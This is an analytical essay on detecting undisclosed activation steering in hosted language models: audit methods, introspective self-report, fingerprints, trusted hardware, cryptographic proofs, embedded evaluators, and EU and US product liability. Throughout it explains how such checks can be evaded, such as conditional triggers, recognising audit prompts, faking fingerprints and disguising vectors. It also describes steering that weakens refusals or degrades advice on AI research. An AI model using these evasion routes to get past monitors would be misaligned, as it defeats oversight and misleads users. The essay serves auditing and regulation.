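An auditor who wants to catch a vector that runs for only two days has to test often. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that hourly tests of one service would cost about $146 a year by Gao and colleagues' method, at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and $0.14 by the paper's own method. The cheaper method uses log-probabilities, which some services return with each token to show how likely the model was to pick it and a few alternatives. An auditor who sees only text needs thousands of answers to notice that a token's probability has dropped from 60 to 58 per cent, but log-probabilities show the drop after a few requests.

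To detect changes in a model, Chauvin and colleagues send it the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and average the log-probabilities over several requests. In experiments on small open models, this detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. They monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, nearly all in open models. When they asked four of the hosts what had happened, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method's main limitation is that only 23 per cent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned log-probabilities.

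Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, got similar accuracy from text alone. They search for border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick its most likely token, but with a border input, rounding errors make the choice vary from one request to the next. Even a slight change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then starts its reply with only one of the two tokens. The auditor therefore needs only a handful of prompts, each repeated a few times.

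They used this method to monitor 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. The method did not work on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the auditor could not see the first token the model wrote. This is a serious drawback for closed models that reason privately before they answer. Users may also have no control over temperature. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes more broadly that outsiders typically see only a fixed interface, while many audit methods assume more access.

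Other researchers look for hosts that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model, a problem closer to conditional steering. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) use the advertised model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. They adjust for any general shift in the answers, which an honest host can cause by choosing a different temperature, and count the answers that still look out of place. When a host substituted another model for 10 per cent of 200 requests, their method had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings. Gao and colleagues' test detected nothing at that rate in the settings where they also tried it. The method of *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which ranks each live answer among many answers from a local copy of the model, also detected nothing at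 that rate.

A model's supposedly random choices can also identify it. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked 16 current models to pick from short lists of things such as numbers, letters or colours. Each model had its own biases, and 250 requests were usually enough to tell one model from another. They calculated the cost of an audit for four of the models, and it ranged from $0.003 to $0.048. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, took a similar approach with random numbers and strings.

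### Would these tests detect steering?

None of these methods seems to have a published test on activation steering. Their main experiments covered other changes:

| Method | What the auditor needs | Changes in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy | Quantisation, watermarks, fine-tuning, swapped models |
| Chauvin and colleagues, log-probabilities | Log-probabilities, now and earlier | Fine-tuning, removed weights, random noise in the weights |
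| Chauvin and colleagues, border inputs | Low temperature and earlier answers | The same |
| Mei and colleagues | The weights | Another model on 5 to 25 per cent of requests |
| Miao and colleagues | A trusted service | Swapped models, altered settings |
| Zhang and colleagues | A trusted service | Swapped models, on all requests or some |

Some of these methods would probably still detect constant steering. Adding a constant vector is equivalent to editing the model's bias, and the more sensitive methods can detect very small edits to weights. Xiong and colleagues also found that their vectors changed next-token probabilities most in the first few tokens of a reply, which are the tokens the cheapest tests use.

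A host could avoid both Chauvin tests by steering only the tokens after the prompt. The tests examine only the first token of the reply, which the model computes from the prompt's activations, so this steering wouldn't change it. Gao and colleagues' test compares longer answers and doesn't have this gap. Mei and colleagues' adjustment for general shifts might hide part of a constant vector's effect. It probably wouldn't hide all of it, because an added system prompt also affects every answer, and they flagged a service that added one in 79 to 99 per cent of their audits.

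A few experiments on steered text bear more directly on the question. *SteerVLM* (2025) steered an image-and-text model and found, using a simple statistical test, very large differences between its steered and unsteered outputs. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) explored whether steering could serve as a watermark. At a high strength, a classifier that used only surface features of the text scored 0.90 for a random vector in a Qwen model and 0.81 for a sentiment vector in a Llama model, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier did best where steering had distorted the text most, so a weaker vector would be harder to detect. These researchers also had labelled examples of steered text, which an auditor of a closed model does not have.

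*Don't Change My View* (2025) describes an audit for "ideological steering" in which the researchers changed the model's views with system prompts rather than vectors. They could reliably detect the change by asking about the affected topic. The same approach might reveal a vector that shifts a model's political views, like those in Siu and colleagues' experiments, if the auditor thought to ask about politics.

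### Steering that affects few requests

Even a very sensitive test can miss conditional steering if the auditor sends the wrong prompts. A vector that switches on only for questions about AI research would never affect a reply to the letter "x" or the continuation of a Wikipedia article about a bank, however many times she sent those prompts. She needs either a sample of prompts that resembles real traffic or a good guess about which subject triggers the steering.

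If steering affects a share p of requests, the chance that n random requests include at least one steered answer is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An auditor needs to send at least n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) requests to have a 95 per cent chance of triggering the steering at least once, where p is the share of requests that trigger it. Anthropic estimates that p is 0.0003 for the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, which means about 10,000 requests. An auditor who guesses which subject triggers the steering needs far fewer. The shares in the last three rows of this table are invented.

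| Requests the auditor sends | Share that steering affects | Requests for a 95 per cent chance of one steered answer |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of all traffic | 0.03% | 9,985 |
| Programming | 1% | 299 |
| Machine learning | 10% | 29 |
| Training large language models | 50% | 5 |

Receiving a steered answer is much easier than recognising it. Suppose the auditor has a method that marks every steered answer, but also marks 1 per cent of ordinary ones. If three of the answers to 10,000 random requests were steered, it would mark those three and about 100 ordinary answers. The number of ordinary answers marked would typically vary by about ten between samples, so she wouldn't notice three more. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the extra marked answers, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, she would need about 1.2 million requests.

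Zhang and colleagues found that the number of requests an auditor needs grows more slowly, roughly doubling when the share of affected requests halves. But this depends on finding signs that almost never appear in ordinary answers, which is easier when the host has swapped the whole model than when it has steered the right one. The lowest share Mei and colleagues tested was 5 per cent, more than 160 times Anthropic's estimate, and even then they often missed the substitution with 200 requests.

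An audit is therefore practical only if the auditor has a good guess about the subject. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) found a similar problem in detecting hidden agendas in model outputs, such as attempts to manipulate users. Classifiers and AI judges that seemed strong in controlled tests failed in open-ended conditions, and using more capable judges did not solve the problem.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that a company could steer answers only for a particular demographic group, political party or individual, whatever the subject. An auditor outside the targeted group could send a million requests from her own account without receiving one steered answer. A dishonest host might also recognise an audit, since hundreds of identical requests to pick a colour would be easy to spot. Miao and colleagues warn that the host could send only the audit prompts to the advertised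 model. Auditors can make their tests harder to recognise by using ordinary-looking prompts and several accounts.

### Why a difference does not reveal its cause

A host can change a model's answers without steering it, by using different chips, quantising the weights, adding a system prompt, changing the sampling settings or sending some requests to another model. Zhang and colleagues compared companies that offered the same model and found differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attributed to quantisation and low-level software. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also reports large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable host.

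An auditor can reduce such false alarms by deciding in advance which configurations count as normal. Mei and colleagues generated reference answers under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations that varied in temperature, quantisation and penalties for repeating words. When they left out the penalties, they wrongly flagged one developer's own service in 27 per cent of audits of short answers. But each configuration the auditor accepts also makes steering with similar effects harder to detect.

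A test can reliably detect a change in a model's outputs without identifying the cause. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test alone cannot distinguish a swapped model from an added search tool or some other change in the serving software. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a theoretical paper on undisclosed steering, argues more generally that when answers are biased, outsiders cannot infer from the bias which part of the system produced it.

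With constant steering, an auditor could not tell from any number of prompts whether the host had added a vector or made the equivalent edit to the bias. If a law required new tests after a change to the weights but not after steering, she could prove that the model had changed without knowing whether the host had broken the law.

Auditors have more success identifying swapped models because they can compare the answers with those of a short list of candidates. With an open model, an auditor could similarly steer her own copy with several likely vectors and look for the closest match. But there is no short list of possible vectors, and a good match would not rule out a system prompt with the same effect.

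The size of the difference is also a poor guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of services on a set of programming tasks and found that the distance between two services' answers explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in the gap between their scores. A harmless hardware change could easily alter a model's wording more than a vector that weakens its refusals under attack. An auditor concerned about safety should therefore also send harmful requests, with and without attack prompts, and compare how often the service and the reference answer them.

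Regulators don't always need to know what caused a problem before they act, as the Volkswagen case showed. An AI regulator could require a provider to explain a persistent change in its model's answers and produce its records of steering, prompts and weights.

### Which steering outsiders could find today

All the two-sample tests need a reference, and outsiders rarely have a good one for a closed model. They can use the developer's official service to check a reseller, but not to check the developer. They can compare the official service's current answers with its earlier ones, but only if someone collected those before the steering began. Anthropic's hidden safeguard was in place from Fable 5's launch, so there were no earlier answers from the model to compare.

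Without a reference, an auditor could look for an unexplained drop in quality. She could plant the same kind of error in two sets of programs, one for training language models and one for forecasting the weather, and ask the model to find it. If the model succeeded on 80 per cent of the weather programs and 60 per cent of the training programs, she would need about 130 programs of each kind for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the gap. She could give both sets to a rival model to check that they were equally difficult. Even then, the developer might have caused the gap by limiting the model's skill during training, as Anthropic openly does with Fable 5.2, rather than by steering it.

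The table gives a rough judgement for each case. The judgements assume the vector is strong enough to change the answers noticeably, because nobody has measured how weak a vector these tests could detect.

| Undisclosed steering | Available reference | Could an outsider find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A host steers every request to an open model | The published weights | Probably, with a few hundred requests |
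| A host steers an open model on one subject | The published weights | Probably, if the auditor guesses the subject |
| A developer starts steering every request to a closed model after launch | Earlier answers | Probably, if someone kept them, but not the cause |
| A developer steers every request from launch | None | Very unlikely |
| A developer steers a closed model on one subject from launch | Other subjects and rival models | Only a large drop in quality, and only as a suspicion |
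| Anyone steers on a subject nobody suspects, or only for certain accounts | Depends on the model | Very unlikely |

A regulator could improve its chances of detecting steering in the third case by collecting answers from every large service from the day each one launches. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 a year per service in the border-input study. Checking more expensive models would cost more, and the regulator would also have to add longer prompts on sensitive subjects, because single-token prompts would rarely trigger conditional steering.

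## Detecting or ruling out steering from inside the system

Outsiders who see only a model's answers will miss most narrow steering, so a regulator might look for evidence inside the system instead. It could ask the model whether anything has altered its activations, require the provider to prove what its servers ran, or send inspectors. Asking the model is easiest but gives the weakest evidence. A proof can tie an answer to a particular configuration, but someone still has to check what that configuration contains.

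### Asking the model whether someone is steering it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models could detect steering. He told them that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. On some trials he added a steering vector for a random word. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, reported detecting the vector and named the word in about 20 per cent of these trials at the best layer and strength. The commercial models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a vector.

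A customer who didn't suspect steering would not give the model this explanation first. When Lindsey left it out and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had detected the vector.

Other researchers have found the same effect in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, even though the researchers had switched the vector off before the model answered. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 words on two much larger models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported a vector in 4 to 54 per cent of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 4 to 32 per cent, with no false alarms in 80 unsteered trials. But the models usually couldn't identify what the researchers had added. When Qwen named a wrong word, it chose "apple" about three-quarters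 of the time. Even with a correct report, an auditor therefore wouldn't know whether the vector made answers more formal or weakened refusals.

A "yes" can also be a side effect of the vector. At one setting where detection worked well, the steered Qwen also claimed in 29 per cent of trials to feel as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still consider the detection real, because at such settings the model said yes to the detection question more often than to any of the absurd questions. In the small models that *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) examined, a general tendency to say yes explained the whole effect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that some models detect injections, but examines whether they represent their own states or merely react to an irregularity. A regulator wouldn't need to settle that question, because detection would be useful either way.

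A model's activations can contain more evidence of steering than its answer does. When Qwen and Llama wrongly denied that a vector had been injected, Lederman and Mahowald found that the odds of a "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without the vector. Later layers pushed the odds back down. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), which uses steering as a watermark, also found traces in the activations that do not show in the meaning of the text, though only within one family of models. An inspector who can read activations might therefore detect steering that the model denies.

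### Training a model to report steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report steering vectors. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. Before training, no model detected more than about 8 per cent of the vectors. After training, the detection rate ranged from 43 per cent for Llama 3 8B to 95.5 per cent for Qwen 2.5 32B, and none falsely reported steering on unsteered text.

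However, the models had learned to recognise only one family of vectors. Gemma 2 9B detected 89 per cent of vectors that the researchers made in the same way as the training vectors, by averaging differences between activations. It detected 1 per cent of those they made by principal component analysis, another common method, and no random ones. The training had taught the models to ignore random vectors as noise, although Korznikov and colleagues got harmful answers by steering with random vectors. A provider could avoid detection by making its vectors with a different method.

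The training also lowered Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent. In all five models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested for this, vectors that pushed towards wrong answers succeeded more often after the training. For Gemma, the success rate rose from 14 to 40 per cent. This is partly because strong steering often makes an ordinary model incoherent, whereas the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The trained Qwen 2.5 32B also complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1 per cent. If a regulator required this training, the trained models would themselves need new safety tests.

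Self-report can't serve as a check on a provider, because the provider controls the model that gives the report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows how easily these reports change in Gemma 3 27B. Removing the model's refusal direction raised its detection of injected steering vectors from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and training a single bias vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on new words. Both changes increased reporting, but a provider could presumably use the same techniques to reduce it.

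The provider could also disguise the vector. In the same experiments, the researchers took vectors that the model usually noticed and replaced their component along one direction with the same component of a vector it usually missed. The detection rate fell from 66 to 39 per cent.

Conditional steering may go undetected without being disguised. If a vector switches on only for questions about AI development, it is off when a customer asks the model whether someone is steering it, so the model could truthfully answer no.

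### Why a signature of the weights misses an added vector

Gambling regulators keep a signature, a kind of checksum, of each approved slot machine program. An inspector on a casino floor computes the signature of the program in a machine and compares it with the approved one. This works because the software that sets the odds is in the files the inspector checks, and because the inspector doesn't rely on the casino to compute the signature.

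A signature of a model's weights changes if the developer writes a steering vector into a bias term, but not if the provider adds the same vector at inference. A regulator could extend the signature to the whole deployed configuration, but some serving software accepts a new vector with each request, and a signature computed at startup would not cover it. Customers of a hosted model also have to trust whatever signature the provider sends.

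A scanner could look for signs of tampering in a model's activations. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes Google's Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS), which measures how clearly the activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing a model's safety training often shrinks the gap between them or changes its direction. AMS classified 10 of 14 model configurations correctly. It can't detect fine-tuning that leaves the gap intact, as in one "uncensored" model that complied with 97 per cent of harmful requests.

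AMS targets altered safety training, and constant steering could be hard for it to detect. Let H be the average activations for harmful requests and B the average for harmless ones. With the same vector added to both, the gap at that layer is

(H + αv) − (B + αv) = H − B

which is exactly what it was before. Later layers might still show a difference. For conditional steering, someone would have to run the scanner on prompts that trigger the vector.

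### Checking the calculation behind an answer

An auditor who has the weights can check individual answers. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) has the host record the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and compress them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The auditor runs the finished text through her own copy of the model and compares the activations. She can process all the tokens at once, so checking an answer is much faster than generating it.

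Computers round numbers differently, so whoever checks the values has to allow for some mismatches. Ong and colleagues found that at most 28 of the 128 values had a different exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its rough size, across different chips and software. They set the limit at 38 mismatches. When the host secretly added a short instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 values differed.

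Ong and colleagues did not test steering in their main experiments. A steering vector with as much effect as the taco instruction would probably fail the check, but a weaker one might pass, since they warn that minor prompt changes and slight fine-tuning are much harder to detect. They reported no errors in their own tests of TOPLOC, but *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports detection rates of 82.59 per cent for TOPLOC and 96.02 per cent for its own method.

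Fingerprints have a more serious weakness against steering. A host can write an answer with the steered model, feed the text to the unsteered model, and send the fingerprints from the second run, which will match. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, point out that fingerprints show only that the text and the activations are consistent, not that the model wrote the text. This loophole does little for a host that wants to save money with a cheaper model, because the host still has to run the real model. But a host that steers isn't trying to save computing power, and the extra pass through the text uses little.

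Karvonen and colleagues close the gap by checking the choice of each token. Common serving software adds a random number to the model's score for each possible next token and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an auditor with the same seed, weights and preceding text can work out which token the model should have picked. Suppose a model is assessing a researcher's plan and its next word is either "good" or "poor":

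| | Score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good", unsteered | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| "poor", unsteered | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| "good", steered | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| "poor", steered | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The unsteered model picks "poor" and the steered one picks "good". The auditor sees "good" in the answer, calculates that the unsteered model would have picked "poor", and records a gap of 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3. Rounding also causes occasional gaps, so she averages over many tokens. In tests of honest services, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The method detected heavy quantisation almost perfectly from 300 tokens, while a subtler change typically took 1,000 to 5,000. The main experiments did not include steering, but a steering vector that changes the wording of answers as much as quantisation does should be about as easy to detect.

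Unlike tests that use only outputs, this method would let an auditor check the exact answer a customer had complained about, without having to guess which subject triggers the steering. The provider would have to store its seeds and fix each one in advance, so that it couldn't try several and keep the answer it preferred.

Anyone can already make a similar check on an open model by setting the temperature to zero. For a closed model, the developer would have to give a trusted auditor the weights, the hidden system prompt and the conversations in question.

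### Signed records from trusted hardware

Some chips let a provider prove what it is running without handing over the weights. The hardware isolates a program from the rest of the server and produces a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). A customer can verify that the signature comes from a genuine chip, then compare the measurement with that of the version an evaluator tested. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that this form of attestation reduced the throughput of Nvidia's H100 chips by 4 to 8 per cent, and by less with larger workloads.

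If the measurement covers the steering file, any change to the vector changes the measurement. But if the program can accept vectors after launch, loading one doesn't change the measurement. So an evaluator would need to read the program and confirm either that it can't load vectors after launch or that it attaches a signed list of active vectors to each answer.

Customers would also have to trust the chipmaker. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that this means trusting the chipmaker's keys, firmware and protection against physical leaks of information. Song adds that the approach doesn't extend to TPUs or Trainium, two other kinds of AI chip.

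### Cryptographic proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, customers don't have to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that binds it to one model. It then attaches a proof to each answer that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof, and neither the commitment nor the proof reveals the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, published on 2 November 2026, presents a prototype called FlashProve.

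A proof that covers the whole calculation would rule out an undisclosed vector. Each layer has to start from the numbers the previous layer produced, and a vector added between layers would change those numbers. The provider could then produce a valid proof only if the vector was part of the committed model.

The main obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. According to Song, proving an answer with FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to read the same text. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a similar range of 70 to 95. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token for the published systems, so a 500-token answer would take between 10 seconds and seven and a half minutes to prove. This estimate is rough because the systems prove different models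 and use different hardware.

Some earlier estimates of proving time were much too high. Ong and colleagues calculated that zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, would take weeks to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, because they counted its 803 seconds once for each token. *Sable* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight per token, so 803 seconds covers about 2,000 tokens. Sable's own proofs are 40 to 64 times faster, partly because of a faster chip, but they don't keep the weights secret.

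Song reduces the cost by proving only random samples of the calculation. The commitment also covers hidden prompts, number formats and the sampling rule, so it describes much more of the deployed configuration than the weights alone. But Song designed the system to catch providers that cut costs. By default, its guarantee allows errors in just under half of the computation, measured by cost, and steering at one layer affects far less than that. As a rough illustration, suppose the steered part is 1/80 of the cost and the system checks 105 samples, the number Song uses in each of three groups of checks. The chance of missing the vector is

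(79/80)¹⁰⁵ ≈ 0.27

A provider that kept making new proofs until one passed would need about four attempts.

The table compares what each method could reveal about a steering vector that the provider had not disclosed.

| Method | What the checker needs | Would it reveal the vector? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature of the weights | The file, or trust in the provider | Only if the vector is in the weights | Negligible |
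| Fingerprints from Ong and colleagues | The weights and the full prompt | A strong one, unless the host makes the fingerprints with the unsteered model | 8 bytes and 0.26 milliseconds per token |
| Recomputed tokens from Karvonen and colleagues | The weights, the full prompt and the seed | Probably, with enough tokens | None for the provider; one pass through the text for the auditor |
| Trusted hardware | A measurement of a program that someone has read | Yes, if the program can't load vectors later | 4–8% of throughput |
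| Proof of the whole calculation | A commitment to a configuration that someone has examined | Yes | About 70–95 times the reading time with FlashProve |

Even with a perfect proof, customers do not know what is in the configuration the provider committed to. A developer could build conditional steering into that configuration from the start and still give a valid proof for every answer. The proof becomes useful for safety once an evaluator has examined and tested the configuration and published its code with the results, because customers can then confirm that they are using the version the evaluator tested.

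### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have recently given outsiders at least some of this access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

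To find hidden steering, these evaluators would have to see the configuration of the servers that answer customers. Employee-level access may not be enough, because a company can restrict those servers to the staff who run them. At OpenAI, what evaluators can see depends on the scope agreed with each group. An evaluator asked to test a model's behaviour before release could do so thoroughly and never see a steering vector that another team added later.

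Evaluators would also need dated records of earlier configurations to catch steering that the company had already removed. Signed measurements from the hardware would help, since the team under inspection couldn't rewrite them. The evaluators could then rerun stored requests with and without the steering vector and measure how it affected refusals and honesty.

Limits on publication could also matter. Anthropic defended its hidden safeguard in June by arguing that people can probe a visible one. By the same reasoning, it could ask METR to redact the subject or threshold that switches a vector on. Such a redaction would be reasonable if the report still disclosed that the company was steering some answers and what the tests had found. Delaying the report could do more harm, because customers might act on weakened answers before it came out.

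Evaluators under these agreements also have less power than a bank examiner, who works for a government agency. The companies let these evaluators in voluntarily. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but those will check compliance rather than safety.

Attestation can cover every request, including those an evaluator can't watch, but it can't show whether a configuration is safe. For that, an evaluator has to find out what the configuration does. In June, both could have helped the researcher who received poor advice on her training run. METR's staff could have reported that the configuration weakened some answers about AI development, and a signed record could have shown her that this configuration had produced her answer. To learn whether the safeguard had affected her request, she would also have needed the record to list the vectors active when the model answered.

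## Who is liable when a steered model causes harm

In the EU, a developer that runs a model on its own servers is generally liable for harm from steering it adds, even if the change is too small to count as a substantial modification. Whether a change is substantial matters more when someone else adds the steering vector. In the US, manufacturers can often defend themselves by proving that another party altered the product after sale. In either system, the injured person may struggle to prove anything about a vector that nobody recorded.

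### What the EU's new directive covers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. It makes a manufacturer pay for damage from a defective product even if it took every reasonable care. Lawyers used to argue about whether software was a product (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), but the new directive explicitly includes it. The preamble, in the Parliament and Council's September 2024 text, adds that this covers software in the cloud and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A hobbyist who gives away a steering vector is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its faults.

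A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public has a right to expect. The test covers the whole product and its foreseeable uses, including some misuse. A developer can't escape liability by publishing a steering vector's possible side effects, because a warning doesn't make a defective product safe.

The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. The researcher who got poor advice about her training run from Claude Fable 5 could not claim under it, nor could a job applicant whom a steered recruitment tool ranked unfairly. They would have to rely on other laws, such as contract, negligence or equal treatment law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability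 in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about whether to revive it.

Claims about wrong answers face another obstacle, because information is not a product under the directive. In the Krone case of 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper defective. AI companies will probably argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. A claimant can reply that the defect is in the software that produced the answer, and that software can cause damage "through its execution", according to the preamble. The claimant seems to have the better argument when a steering vector caused the wrong answer, since the company changed how the software works, but courts have not yet decided this.

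### Substantial modification and control

The directive's definition of substantial modification starts from product safety law. If that law has a threshold for the product in question, the same threshold applies to liability. For a high-risk AI system, this probably means the definition in the AI Act. If there is no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it meets both of these conditions:

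- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer did not foresee the change in its initial risk assessment.
- It makes the product more dangerous, or dangerous in a new or different way.

(The preamble is looser, and treats a change in the product's risk profile as enough by itself.)

Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector would probably meet both conditions, because it changed how readily Llama 3 answered requests and made harmful answers much more likely. The tiny amount of compute it used would not matter. A vector that the manufacturer had covered in its risk assessment would not count, however much it changed the model.

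Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes liable as its manufacturer. The manufacturer has control if it makes the change, authorises or consents to someone else's change, or can still supply software updates. A developer therefore keeps control of a model while it runs that model on its own servers.

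Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within their control. A developer that steers its own hosted model therefore can't argue that the model was safe at launch, whether the steering vector counts as an update or a modification.

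Whether steering counts as a substantial modification still matters for models already on the market, which remain under the 1985 directive. The new directive's preamble treats a substantially modified product as new from the date of the change. If a developer added steering in 2027 to a model from June 2026, the new rules would arguably apply only if the steering was a substantial modification. Such a modification also restarts the ten-year period after which most claims expire.

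A developer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer's own ignorance is no excuse. This defence looks weak for most vectors, because researchers have already published experiments on the side effects of steering and a developer can test a vector before using it.

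### How far member states have got

A directive doesn't bind private companies until each country writes it into national law, and the deadline for this one is 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished by late summer. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven were at an early stage, and the law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

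Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill in parliament as of 4 December. A committee of Sweden's parliament backed a bill that would take effect only on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

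Countries cannot set a generally higher or lower level of protection, but some differences remain. Finland's draft leaves out the defence for undiscoverable defects (Covington, 2025, updated August 2026), whereas Germany, Sweden and at least seven other countries keep it. Countries also differ on evidence. Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile existing information into new documents, which could include a history of the steering vectors it used. Finland's would let courts decide only how the company presents existing evidence.

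### Altered products in American law

American product liability law comes mostly from state courts. Many of them follow section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1965. Under section 402A, a seller is liable for an unreasonably dangerous product only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". A maker can therefore defend itself by showing that someone else substantially altered the product.

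In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court ruled for the machine's maker. The court limited this protection in Liriano v. Hobart (1998), where an employer had removed the guard from a meat grinder. It held that a maker can still be liable for failing to warn users about the danger of such a change. Courts in many other states give more weight to whether the maker could have foreseen the alteration.

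The defence doesn't cover changes the maker itself makes later. A claimant can argue that the updated version is the product the maker supplied, or that the maker was negligent in changing it. Courts developed these rules for goods that leave a factory once, so the rules offer little guidance on a model that can change between two requests. The Institute's 1998 Restatement also recognises a duty to give a warning after a sale when a reasonable seller would give one. A developer that discovered a steering vector's dangerous side effect and told nobody could breach that duty.

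It is becoming easier to argue that an AI service is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of Garcia v. Character Technologies, a lawsuit a mother brought after her son's suicide. The judge treated the company's chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The EU draws a similar distinction between software and information. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

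California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or blame another party, so a developer can still argue that someone else's alteration of the model caused the harm. US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. As introduced, the bill would create federal product liability claims against AI developers and extend liability to companies that deploy a system after substantially modifying it.

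### One injury, three versions

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to remove mould from his bathroom and mentions the two cleaning products he owns, which release chlorine gas when mixed. In safety tests, the model almost always warns about this. A steering vector meant to shorten answers makes it leave out the warning. The man mixes the products and spends a week in hospital.

**The developer adds the vector.** In the EU, the man must prove that the chatbot was less safe than people have a right to expect, that he was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. His saved conversation is good evidence of everything except the injury, and he doesn't have to show that a vector existed. If he used another company's app, he can also sue that company, even if it knew nothing about the steering. That company could then try to recover the money from the developer. In the US, he would probably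 claim a defective design or a failure to warn, and the developer could not use the alteration defence, because nobody else altered the model.

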